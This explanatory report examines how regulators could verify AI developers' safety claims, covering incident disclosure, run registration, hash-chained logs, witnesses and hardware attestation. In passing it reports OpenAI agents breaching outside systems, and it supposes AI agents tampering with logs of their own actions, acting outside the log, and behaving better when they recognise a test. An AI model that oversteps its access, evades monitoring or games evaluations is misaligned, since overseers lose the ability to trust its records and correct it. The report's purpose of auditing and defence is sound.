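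Whatever the reason, any outsider who assessed OpenAI's safety record on 1 September would have missed the incident, even if every document they read was accurate.

A legal deadline that runs from discovery, such as California's 15 days, would limit only part of such a delay. (This leaves aside whether the breach would meet California's definition of a critical safety incident.) If OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, because the length of that period depends on how soon and how thoroughly a developer searches its own logs.

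Searching for incidents can take a lot of computing power and money. OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing past training incidents, after learning that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. By early October it was using around 7,000 chips to help review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. A developer that searched less would find fewer incidents and could still meet every deadline that starts at discovery. Regulators may therefore need to require developers to search for incidents as well as report them.

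Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations before it fully understood an incident, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Early notices will contain mistakes, so a regulator that wants early notices has to accept corrections without treating each one as a sign of falsification.

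OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Australia plans to require immediate reporting in a law due to go before parliament in 2027. Until then, companies decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' Czech-language report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

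### Limiting the developer's choices

Registering every run before anyone knows its result would expose best-of-N reporting. Each entry would specify the model version, the test, the number of questions, the scoring rule and the period or system that the result will cover. The developer would later have to file a result for each entry or explain why there was none. A verifier who found 27 entries and one result could ask for the other 26. Leading medical journals have required registration of clinical trials since 2005, partly to stop researchers from withholding disappointing results.

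Registration does not have to reveal trade secrets. The developer could file a cryptographic commitment to each entry, so that competitors would learn only the number of runs. It would eventually have to open every commitment to the verifier. Otherwise, it could register the same test under several scoring rules and reveal only the most favorable entry.

Deciding which runs count is difficult in practice. Developers test models constantly, and many runs crash or serve only to find a bug. A register of every job would fill up with these, and a developer could dismiss a bad score as a debugging run. Making the developer label each run before its score is visible would partly solve this.

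A different remedy is needed when the developer chooses the sample. The developer first commits to the full data set and states how many entries it contains. The verifier then selects entries using random numbers that the developer could not have predicted. In the loan example, the company would commit to all 1,000 decisions and the auditor would pick the 200. The auditor would have to count any decisions the company could not produce against it, because otherwise the company could hide unfavorable decisions by claiming to have lost the records.

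Random samples measure common events well but often miss rare ones. If one agent session in 10,000 contains a serious violation, a random sample of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of containing none. A verifier looking for such violations would have to search the whole committed file, probably with software.

A commitment also covers only what the developer put in the file. If the developer removed a session before making the commitment, the verifier could never sample it, and a log that omits a run can still pass every signature check. A register likewise cannot reveal a run that nobody registered.

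A run is harder for a developer to hide if it needs other people to carry it out. On Chatbot Arena, a variant receives votes only if LMArena admits it, so LMArena knows how many variants each developer has tested. Singh and colleagues recommend two rules that LMArena could enforce: permanently publishing the score of every submitted variant, and capping private testing, for example at three variants at a time.

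A regulator could gain similar control over a safety test by keeping each new set of questions secret until the developer registers a run. The developer could still rehearse on similar questions, but a lucky rehearsal score would not carry over. A model that usually scores 90% but got 93% by chance would still score 90% on average on the new questions.

Training runs are harder to control in this way, because a developer with its own chips and data can start one without asking anybody. A register that lists four runs looks the same whether the developer carried out four or five. To find the fifth, a verifier needs evidence from outside the register, such as the chips' electricity use or the account of an employee who worked on the run.

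## What signed and hash-chained logs prove

A log cannot show an event that nobody entered, but cryptography can make it tamper-evident. This means its owner can still alter or delete the file, but someone who checks it properly will notice.

### A chain of three entries

If a developer stored a separate hash beside each log entry, a verifier could detect an edited entry but not the removal of an entry together with its hash. A hash chain deals with this by computing each hash from the new entry and the hash before it. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. For entries X₁, X₂ and X₃, the chain is

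C₁ = H(X₁), C₂ = H(C₁ ‖ X₂), C₃ = H(C₂ ‖ X₃).

Suppose the three entries record how heavily one of the invented developer's chips was used on day 40, and somebody later changes the second entry from 40% to 4%. The table uses single letters in place of the 64-character hashes.

| | Original log | Second entry edited | Second entry edited and later hashes recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 and its hash | 41%, A | 41%, A | 41%, A |
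| Entry 2 and its hash | 40%, B | 4%, B | 4%, P |
| Entry 3 and its hash | 39%, C | 39%, C | 39%, Q |
| Result of recomputing the chain | Everything fits | Entry 2 does not fit its hash | Everything fits, but the chain ends in Q |

The middle column shows a careless edit, which anyone with the file can detect. In the last column the editor has repaired the chain, so only a verifier who already holds C can detect the edit. C depends on all three entries, so the verifier can use it to detect a change, deletion or reordering anywhere in them. The verifier's copy must be recent, because if the verifier last visited when the chain ended in B, the developer could drop the third entry unnoticed.

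A signature on the final hash covers the whole log up to that point, so the developer can't easily disown the log in a dispute.

### Finding one entry among a million

Hash chains are slow to check because a verifier has to work through every later entry to confirm that an old one belongs to the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that the proof takes about 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million. Their design uses a Merkle tree, which reduces the proof to 3 kilobytes.

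To build a Merkle tree, the developer hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. The seven-entry tree below follows an example in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), an experimental specification for public logs of website certificates. Here h12 means the hash of h1 and h2 joined together.

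```
                    root
                /          \
           h1234            h567
          /     \          /    \
       h12       h34     h56     h7
      /  \      /  \     /  \     |
     h1  h2    h3  h4   h5  h6    |
     |   |     |   |    |   |     |
     1   2     3   4    5   6     7
```

Suppose the verifier holds only the root and wants to know whether entry 4 is in the log. The developer sends entry 4 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h3, h12 and h567. The verifier hashes the entry to get h4, combines it with h3 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h567. If the result equals the root, entry 4 was in the log when the developer computed that root. To fake a proof, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do in practice.

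Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A proof for the invented developer's chip log of 1.3 billion lines would need at most 31. The verifier also learns nothing about the other entries if the developer added a random number to each before hashing, as in a commitment.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the verifier kept the root h1234 from when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. The developer sends h567, and the verifier combines it with h1234. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Most proofs need more than one hash, because the old log rarely ends exactly where the new tree first splits, but a proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21.

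Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to search such a log without trusting its owner to report every match. Suppose the software that records an agent's actions flags each file deletion. Every hash in the tree then carries a flag if any entry beneath it has one. When a verifier asks for all deletions, the developer can skip the unflagged branches, and the verifier can check that none of them carried a flag. The resulting list contains every flagged entry in the log, but it would lack any deletion that the software failed to flag or record.

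### Keys that the machine erases

An intruder may gain control of a log only after it has started recording. For example, an employee may break into the logging machine to hide a mistake, or an AI agent may gain access to the server that stores records of its own actions. In both cases, the intruder is trying to rewrite earlier entries that were accurate when recorded.

Schneier and Kelsey addressed this problem in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* and its journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Their logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the new hash. This code works like a signature, except that the same secret key both creates and checks it. The logging machine then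 hashes the key to produce the next one and erases the old one.

An intruder who takes over after entry 500 will find key 501. Forging entry 300 would require key 300, which the intruder cannot recover because nobody can run the hash function backwards. The trusted machine can compute key 300 by hashing forward from the starting key. The intruder could delete the last 50 entries but could not write believable replacements, so the trusted machine would detect the gap when it next received the log. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward security.

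It does not protect entries written after the takeover because, as Schneier and Kelsey point out, the intruder then controls what the machine writes.

A developer that owns the logging machine has an intruder's access from the first entry. It can copy the starting key before the machine erases it, then calculate every later key. Having a regulator choose the starting key would not help, because the developer's machine must receive the key to use it. Forward security therefore protects an honest developer's records against a dishonest employee or agent, but it gives a regulator little protection against the developer.

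### When the developer holds the keys

Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger writes and signs the whole log and is untrustworthy throughout. Such a logger can change one line on day 40, recompute every later hash and sign the result. An ordinary computer could recompute the hashes within hours, even for 1.3 billion lines. The new file would pass every internal check.

An outsider who kept the old root can expose the rewrite, as with the nightly commitments to the chip log. A signed root, together with the number of entries it covers, is a checkpoint. If a regulator holds the checkpoint for day 40, the developer must later produce a consistency proof from it to the current log, which it cannot do after rewriting any entry the checkpoint covers. Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody must ask for these proofs, because a developer that knows nobody will check a particular checkpoint can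 tamper with the entries that only this checkpoint fixes.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) applies the idea to companies that want to keep their logs private. It is an individual's draft for an internet standard and is still in progress. Under the draft, a company keeps every entry and sends only checkpoints to outsiders, called witnesses. A company that publishes checkpoints must declare the longest interval it will leave between them, so that outsiders can notice a missing one. It must also name its witnesses, and a witness it runs itself does not count.

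The interval between witnessed checkpoints determines how long the company has to falsify entries. If checkpoints are hourly, an employee could invent an entry for 9.05 at 9.50, but an entry invented the next morning would be out of order in the log. Entries made since the last witnessed checkpoint are no better protected than those in an unwitnessed log.

### Two versions of the same log

A developer with several readers could also keep two logs. It could show the regulator a version that omits a certain training run and show a customer the version that includes it. Each log would only be appended to, so each reader would receive valid consistency proofs. This is called a split view, and neither reader can detect it alone.

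Certificate Transparency, the system that Laurie and colleagues specify, has the same problem. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and a wrongly issued certificate lets an impostor pose as a bank, for example. Public logs of certificates allow the bank to look for any issued in its name. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log could defeat this purpose by showing the impostor's certificate to the victim's browser but hiding it from the bank, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers of the log could detect this by comparing their checkpoints, a practice known as gossip, but the specification doesn't define how.

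Witnesses, a later addition, make this comparison routine. A witness stores the last checkpoint it accepted from a log. When the log's operator presents a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof between the two and adds its signature only if the proof is valid. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, recommends that readers require them from a quorum of witnesses before trusting a log. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists several public witnesses that the company runs alongside its certificate logs. Support is uneven, however, and transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* described witnessing as a planned feature of its log software.

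The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses a developer must corrupt to maintain two versions of a log. Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers accept any checkpoint with three signatures. Two versions need six signatures, so at least one witness must sign both. An honest witness will refuse, so the developer must corrupt at least one. If readers require four signatures, the two versions need eight, and the developer must corrupt at least three witnesses. However, under the stricter rule, readers can't accept new checkpoints whenever two witnesses are offline. Both calculations assume that all readers rely on the same five witnesses. If the regulator and the customer trusted entirely separate groups of witnesses, the developer could give each group its own version.

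A split view is risky for the developer because it leaves signed evidence. Two checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots cannot both come from one honest log. Anyone who obtained both could prove misconduct, unless the developer could show that somebody had stolen its key.

Some designers use secure hardware instead of witnesses, but this does not automatically remove the problem. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that a provider could write to one log and show its users another, even if the hardware confirmed that both logs were running the correct software. Their system ties the AI service to one log, which users can identify by its public key.

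### Two histories with the same records

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a digital licence for AI systems, backed by hashed evidence. Anyone could recompute the hashes to check the evidence's integrity, which Saparning describes as "eliminating reliance on vendor trust". The vendor could still have hashed a false or incomplete file, so this claim goes too far, as does the "ground truth" claim made for Traccia's ledger. Mih is more careful, warning that perfect witnessing does not make false records true, and that his design cannot rule out a second log that the company never showed to anyone.

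Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give a short proof of what such logs cannot show. They consider claims that every action of a certain kind followed a stated policy, such as "a person approved every email the agent sent". After reading the records, a verifier may find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action that it did not take.
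- An independent writer, such as the gateway that handles a company's outgoing email, is outside the audited party's control. It accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge its records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder really gave it.

Zhao and colleagues call a decision rule sound if it never labels a false claim "supported" or a true claim "contradicted". Their lemma concerns two possible histories that would leave the verifier with the same records, although the claim is true in one and false in the other. Because the rule uses only those records, it must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

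Now suppose the verifier has only the agent's log, which lists three approved emails.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | Three, all approved | The same three, and a fourth without approval |
| Entries in the agent's log | Three | The same three |
| Hash chain and signature | Valid | Valid |
| Checkpoint held by a witness | Root of the three entries | The same root |
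| "A person approved every email" | True | False |

Everything the verifier can read is the same in both columns. This can happen with a log of any length, because a history in which the claim is true produces the same log as that history plus one unlogged violation. A sound rule that reads only the audited party's records can therefore never find such a claim supported. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't change this, because the developer computes them from the log's entries and the fourth email was never logged. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications.

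They apply the same reasoning to approvals. If the only record that a person approved an email comes from the agent's software, the software could have written the same record without any approval.

The proof is simple, and its conclusion may be obvious to an experienced auditor. In practice, it shows that a verifier should ask for a record that would have been different if the violation had happened.

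### The fourth email

A gateway's log may not be enough to prove that an AI agent followed a policy. Zhao and colleagues show this with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Under the firm's policy, before the agent emails any attachment outside the firm, a person must approve the recipient and the exact attachment through an authorisation server, a program that issues and logs permissions. The firm claims that the agent followed this policy throughout March.

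In one version of the case, the agent's log contains three such emails, and its signature and hash chain are valid. But the gateway's log contains four from the agent's account, and the authorisation server has no permission matching the fourth.

This looks like a violation. The agent might have sent the email by a route its logging software did not cover, or the software might have dropped the entry. Since no outsider held a checkpoint, somebody might also have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain. But people at the firm can also use the agent's account, and if an employee sent the fourth email by hand, it falls outside a claim about what the agent sent.

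All three logs are the same in the history where the agent sent the fourth email and the history where an employee did. By the lemma, the verdict on that email is therefore "undecidable", even though the gateway's log proves that somebody sent it. The verifier could have told the two histories apart if the gateway had also recorded which program submitted each email.

### Why one violation is enough

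Another email in the same case has a clearer outcome. The agent's own log records that the agent sent a document to a press address, and the gateway confirms the delivery. A user had clicked to confirm the email in the agent's chat window, but the policy required permission from the authorisation server. That server's log contains no such permission, so if the log is complete for the relevant period, the email broke the policy.

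That one email contradicts the claim about the whole of March, no matter how many other records are missing. To support the claim, a verifier would have to match every delivery in March to a permission and show that no email could have bypassed the gateway.

The same asymmetry applies to the hypothetical developer's declaration of 0.9 × 10^25 operations. If authentic log lines for the declared model add up to more than 10^25, they refute the declaration, even if half the log is missing. A total of 0.9 × 10^25 would not confirm it, because the log may omit some chips.

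Even to show a contradiction, a verifier needs some evidence that the records are complete when the violation is the absence of something, such as a permission. For a third email, the firm had lost the authorisation server's log when it moved its storage. A permission might have existed, so Zhao and colleagues again return "undecidable" and report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

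That separate finding matters because a regulator that treated "undecidable" as a pass would reward developers for keeping worse records. The agent's honest entry about the press email helped to establish a violation, while the missing entry for the fourth email left it unclear who had sent that email. A regulator could remove this incentive by requiring particular records in advance and penalising their absence, whether or not it can prove what happened.

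### If the independent writer is wrong

Zhao and colleagues constructed the email case as a teaching example and did not test their method on a working agent. Real gateways have faults, and the people who run them may be under pressure from their employers.

If a gateway fails to record an email, a verifier may wrongly find a claim supported. If the gateway attributes an employee's email to the agent, or the authorisation server loses a permission without anyone noticing, the verifier may wrongly find a claim contradicted. The verifier will find some of these faults by comparing the logs in both directions, for example when the agent's log contains an email that the gateway missed.

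The negative results still hold if the gateway can make mistakes or the developer can invent entries. These possibilities only add to the number of possible histories, and the lemma requires just two that leave the same records. However, verdicts of "supported" or "contradicted" become less certain. A rule that must never be wrong would seldom return either verdict, so a practical auditor has to accept some risk of error.

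The risk from gateway errors depends on whether they are random. If a gateway misses one email in 1,000 at random, an agent that hides a forbidden email from its own log still has a 99.9% chance of leaving a trace at the gateway. A developer that knows when the gateway will be down for maintenance can time the email to make a trace much less likely.

Collusion is worse, because the second record then adds nothing. The verifier should treat a colluding gateway operator as part of the audited party and ask which independent records remain. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorisation server. Their logs may be independent enough for a manager checking on the team behind the agent. But a regulator checking the firm would need a record from outside it, perhaps from the recipients' email providers, because all three logs belong to the firm.

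## Attesting the process that produced a log

A verifier can still ask for evidence about the program that wrote the logs when all of them belong to the firm under investigation. Process attestation is cryptographic evidence that a particular program, running on particular hardware, produced a set of log entries. Log attestation shows only that the entries are authentic and have not changed since someone signed or committed to them.

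A program can write false entries from the start, as when someone sets the program for a safety test to print 97% whatever the model does. Process attestation could expose this, because the altered program would have a different hash from the approved one.

### How remote attestation works

Process attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so the machine's administrators and operating system can't read or change what the program is doing. Intel's SGX protects a single program this way. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a confidential virtual machine, a whole simulated computer with its own operating system.

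Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what such an environment contains. For the safety test, it would work as follows:

1. The developer loads the testing program into the trusted execution environment, and the processor hashes it. This hash is the program's measurement.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The program runs the test and hashes the result file.
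4. The processor signs the measurement, the nonce and the hash of the result together. Its signing key stays inside the hardware, and the manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The verifier checks the signed statement and compares the measurement with a reference value, the known hash of the approved program.

The processor signs m ‖ n ‖ H(R), where m is the measurement, n is the nonce, R is the result file and H is the hash function.

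*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) requires the verifier to check that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the nonce is fresh. The verifier must also hash the result file it received and compare that hash with H(R). Otherwise the developer could attach a genuine statement to a different file.

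One hardware statement can be enough for many log lines, so a chip log with 1.3 billion lines doesn't need a separate statement for each. The logging program can create a signing key inside the trusted execution environment, and the hardware's statement can cover the matching public key. The program then signs its log with the private key, which the developer never holds.

The developer still controls the disk and the power switch. It could delete the log file or stop the logger for an hour, so the verifier also needs checkpoints and numbered entries to notice a gap.

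The table compares process attestation with the other two kinds of evidence.

| Failure | Log attestation | Process attestation | Independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry after the logger wrote it | Exposes it if the verifier holds an earlier checkpoint | Exposes it if the hardware's statement covers the original output | Exposes it if the edit makes the two records conflict |
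| An altered logger writes false entries | Does not expose it | Exposes it if the verifier knows the approved program's hash | Exposes it if its writer recorded the same events |
| An honest logger receives false input | Does not expose it | Does not expose it, unless attestation also covers the source of the input | Exposes it if its writer did not rely on the same input |
| The event goes to a different log, or happens on a machine without a logger | Does not expose it | Does not expose it, unless the statement ties the program to one log and all the work passes through that program | Exposes it if the event passes its writer |

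Process attestation therefore helps most against an altered logger. Even there, a verifier has to know which program to expect.

### Rebuilding the program

A measurement identifies a program but does not show what the program does. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that the software's developer usually supplies the reference value. If the software is secret, the verifier learns only that a program with the stated hash is running. An AI developer could therefore supply the hash of a logger that falsifies or omits records, and every check would succeed.

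To avoid this, the verifier can read the program's source code, compile it and check whether the result has the attested hash. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same program. If the compiler inserts the time of day into the program, for example, the hash will change with each build.

*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) found that reproducible builds were rare among 115 deployments of software for trusted execution environments. Only 27 came with both the source code and a reference to compare it with. The researchers compiled 25 of these, but they could reproduce the measurement of only seven using public documentation. Help from developers raised the total to 10 of 115, or about 9%.

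Some of the obstacles were trivial. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for confidential applications, produced the right hash once its developers revealed the name of the folder they had compiled it in. Versions of the database MongoDB and the web server Nginx generated a new security certificate during every build, so no two builds could match. In Secret Network, a blockchain platform, the official program included a signature made with an undisclosed key, so nobody outside the project could confirm that the program came from the published code.

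Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers, 10 of whom said that they neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility.

The sample is mostly open-source projects for Intel's SGX. Academic prototypes made up 27% of it, and none of them was reproducible. An AI developer under a legal duty might do better. Three of the seven projects built with tools designed for reproducibility were reproducible, compared with about 5% of those with no specified build system. A component of the messaging app Signal was also reproducible. Better documentation could have solved most of the identified problems, so a regulator could reasonably refuse to accept an attestation until it had rebuilt the program.

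Rebuilding links the program to its source code, but somebody still has to read that code, because a line that divides every chip's utilisation by ten would produce the same hash on every rebuild.

### Programs that the developer keeps secret

A developer may refuse to show the source code of its logger, perhaps because the code would reveal how its data centre works. Imamura proposes to replace the verifier's review with two other attested programs, both of which must be open to public inspection. One compiles the secret source code, and the other runs automated checks on it. Each runs in a trusted execution environment and produces a signed certificate. The verifier then links three pieces of evidence:

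- The audit certificate connects the hash of the source code to the results of the checks.
- The build certificate connects the same source hash to the hash of the finished program.
- Ordinary remote attestation shows that a program with that hash is running.

If the hashes match, the running program came from the source code that underwent the checks, and the verifier has seen neither.

What the attestation proves depends on which checks were run. Imamura's prototype checked a Python script for correct syntax and common security flaws, and the paper reports no running times. A security scanner would not flag a logger that divides utilisation by ten, because the arithmetic creates no vulnerability. To catch it, a regulator would need a check designed to detect false readings, such as feeding the program known counter readings and comparing its output with the expected values.

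The developer could also run many audits and disclose only the favourable certificates. Imamura therefore recommends that verifiers specify in advance the checks they require. This is a form of the registration that would limit best-of-N reporting.

### Changes after launch

The measurement of a confidential virtual machine usually describes its state at launch. The machine may load new programs later, so one that started with the approved logger could be running a different logger a week later. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) addresses this problem on AMD hardware by adding a monitor inside the virtual machine that has more authority than the operating system. Before a program file or software library can run, the monitor hashes it and compares the hash with an approved list. The monitor also keeps a log of these decisions that a verifier can check against a fresh attestation.

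Mao and Chang report that their monitor's overhead is acceptable. The monitor covers executable files, so verifiers would need a separate check to detect a changed settings file that made an approved logger skip certain chips.

### Old statements

An attestation can also mislead because it is out of date. Suppose a developer ran an approved logger in March and replaced it with an altered one in April. An attestation from March would still have a valid signature and the expected measurement, but it could not contain a nonce that the verifier first chose in April. The verifier could therefore detect the old attestation by comparing the nonces.

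Programmers can easily forget to compare the nonce. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) examined an open-source program for checking attestations, which has separate modules for different kinds of hardware. Two of the five modules examined, both for security chips known as TPMs, checked the signature and the measurement but never compared the nonce. When Sokolov tested one of them, it accepted a statement replayed from an earlier session. Sokolov found the same omission in the other by reading its code.

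But the program's final report displayed the current nonce, so the comparison appeared to have taken place. After Sokolov added one line of code and a rule for comparing the two numbers, the software rejected the same replayed statement. A contributor to the project submitted part of the fix in July 2026.

Sokolov used a simulated security chip, but the fault was in the verifier's software and did not depend on the chip. Project Veraison is a reference implementation, and no regulator is known to use it. A regulator could check its own system for the same mistake by submitting an old statement and confirming that the system rejects it.

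A certificate doesn't need a nonce if it shows that a particular audit of a particular file gave a particular result, because this will still be true next month. Imamura leaves nonces out of such certificates for this reason. The certificates can still become untrustworthy if someone finds a flaw in the hardware that issued them. The manufacturer then revokes its approval, and the developer must repeat the audit.

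### Input that arrives already false

An attested logger will record 4% for a chip running at 40% if the software that supplies the reading has already changed it. To prevent this, the protected area has to include the source of the reading. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected mode in which a confidential virtual machine can verify the chip and then exchange data with it securely. A logger inside that virtual machine could take readings from the verified chip without passing them through the developer's ordinary software.

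Bicakci's design for grant applications shows how hard it can be to protect the whole path from submission to score. A public agency uses a language model to help score proposals, and applicants want evidence that it used the declared model and scoring rules on their submission. The agency first converts each file to plain text and removes hidden instructions that might manipulate the model. A trusted execution environment then scores the text and signs a record containing the score and hashes of the original file, the converted text, the model and the scoring rules.

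The conversion happens outside the trusted execution environment. If the conversion dropped a paragraph, the hardware would correctly attest that the declared model had scored the shortened text. Applicants could confirm the hash of the file they submitted, but an auditor would have to repeat the conversion to find the missing paragraph. Bicakci also stresses that attestation does not show whether the score was fair.

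An AI safety test has the same weakness if someone filters the questions or the model's answers before they reach the attested program.

### Work outside the protected area

If the hypothetical developer installed attested loggers on only 3,000 of its 10,000 chips, the verifier would learn nothing from them about the other 7,000, so it still needs a trustworthy count of the chips.

With AI agents, the equivalent problem is an action that bypasses the log. Shiina and colleagues designed their system for confidential AI services so that the agent can't send a user's data out of the protected area until the log has confirmed an entry with the exact contents, recipient and reason. The log numbers each user's entries and signs the latest number, so a user who receives entries 1 to 49 and a signed total of 50 knows that entry 50 is missing.

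The evaluation covered 723 tasks in which an agent used simulated shopping, music and other services. The average task took 154.34 seconds with the log and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44%. The servers that received the agent's requests kept their own count, and all 13,402 requests they counted matched an entry in the log.

That result shows the system worked when its operators wanted it to. The researchers also caused failures on purpose and found that the agent didn't send data when the log could not confirm the entry. But a provider could run a second copy of the agent on an ordinary machine, and the second copy's actions would not appear in the first copy's log. Users can protect themselves from being switched to the second copy by verifying the connection before sending data. If the provider uses the agent only for internal work, however, a regulator has no such connection to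 check.

### Running a safety test on protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete design for AI compliance. An auditor supplies a testing program and questions, and the developer supplies a model. Both encrypt their material so that only the trusted execution environment can read it. This prevents the auditor from copying the model and the developer from training it on the questions.

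The environment runs the test and issues a statement that covers the hashes of the model, the testing program, the questions and the final score. This statement goes into a public log. When users later query the model, the service can attest that it has loaded a model with the same hash. This would help prevent the kind of confusion that arose over Llama 4 Maverick.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. They used a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into memory, and ran 500 prompts on each of three tests. The table gives the price and speed per token (a word or part of a word).

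| | Protected processor | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this ratio is for the ordinary processor. By the prices in their table, the protected test cost about 48 times as much as the GPU test. Most of the difference came from not using a GPU, since protection only about doubled the price. They expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

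The GPU's accuracy score was higher, probably because it ran an uncompressed model and because the setups differed in how much text the model could handle at once. Another difficulty is that the design lets a developer test a compressed model and offer users the full one, with a separate attestation that the first came from the second. Users would then receive a genuine score for a model slightly different from the one answering them. A safety regulator should be wary of this, because compression might change how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

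The hardware also does not force anyone to publish a bad result. Whoever runs the machine can disconnect it before it sends the statement, then try again, so auditors would still need to register each run before it starts. If a model recognises the test and behaves unusually well, its score will be misleading even though the statement records it correctly.

### Signed claims about training

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signed claims about how a model was produced. Some cover the training data, the code and its settings, the software environment, the type of chip, the start and end times, and a hash of the training logs. Others cover the release, such as security scan results and whether the model's files contain executable code. Each claim includes the hash of the model it describes, so a developer can't transfer it to another model unnoticed.

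Before an organisation uses the model, an automated gate checks the claims and admits the model, blocks it or sets it aside for human review. Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well the gate works or how much it slows an organisation down.

The gate mainly defends against outsiders who replace a model or hide malicious code in it. It offers less protection against the model's own developer, which could sign a false description of its training. The signature would show who made the claim, which could matter in court, but not which program had produced the training log. The proposal could provide that evidence if the training software ran in a trusted execution environment and signed the claims there. Even then, the listed claims don't include the number of chips, which a verifier would need to estimate the total computation.

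### The cost on AI chips

Process attestation adds far less overhead on protected GPUs than it did in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, though measurements vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 reduced tokens processed per second by 4–8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports larger reductions of 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another, and delays for users rose by roughly 21–30%.

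Part of the variation comes from how the chip is used. Data entering or leaving a protected GPU must be encrypted, which adds overhead to each exchange. That overhead matters less when the GPU does a lot of work between exchanges. *EnclaveX* (2026) found this on the newer H200, where the performance penalty shrank as the system processed larger batches and longer inputs.

Configuration can matter even more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine with Nvidia's B200 chips. Protection slowed standard software by 30–40% and a carefully configured system by about 1–3%. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, so an independent repeat would be useful.

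Most of these figures concern inference, in which a finished model answers requests. Training a large model also requires heavy traffic between chips, and Asad and Grunseid identify encrypting that traffic as a separate source of slowdown. A 90-day training run would take about one to three days longer if it lost 1–3% of its speed, and more than three weeks longer if it lost 20%. Asad and Grunseid ran their experiments on a single machine, so their results can't show where in this range a cluster of 10,000 chips would fall.

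GPU attestation shows that a genuine chip is in its protected mode, but it doesn't count the operations performed for a training run. An attested program would have to do the counting, and a verifier would have to review and rebuild that program like any other.

### When the developer owns the machine

All of these designs depend on the hardware keeping its signing key secret from its owner. A large AI developer may have the machines in its own building. Imamura notes that research has shown that someone with physical access can forge attestations. A forged attestation could have the right measurement, a fresh nonce and a valid signature, so none of the verifier's checks would expose it.

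Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise. That is defensible for their main customers, who rent machines from a cloud company and want protection from its administrators and other tenants, but usually have little reason to suspect the company of tampering with its own hardware. A regulator has to consider such tampering when the company under investigation owns the machine. Schnabl and colleagues include physical attackers among those their design should withstand, so their claim needs the same qualification.

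Attestation is still useful against people and programs without physical access. An employee working remotely, or an AI agent that had gained control of a server's operating system, would still need to find a flaw in the software or the processor to replace an attested logger without being detected. A developer that wants to protect its own records from such tampering has good reason to use attestation.

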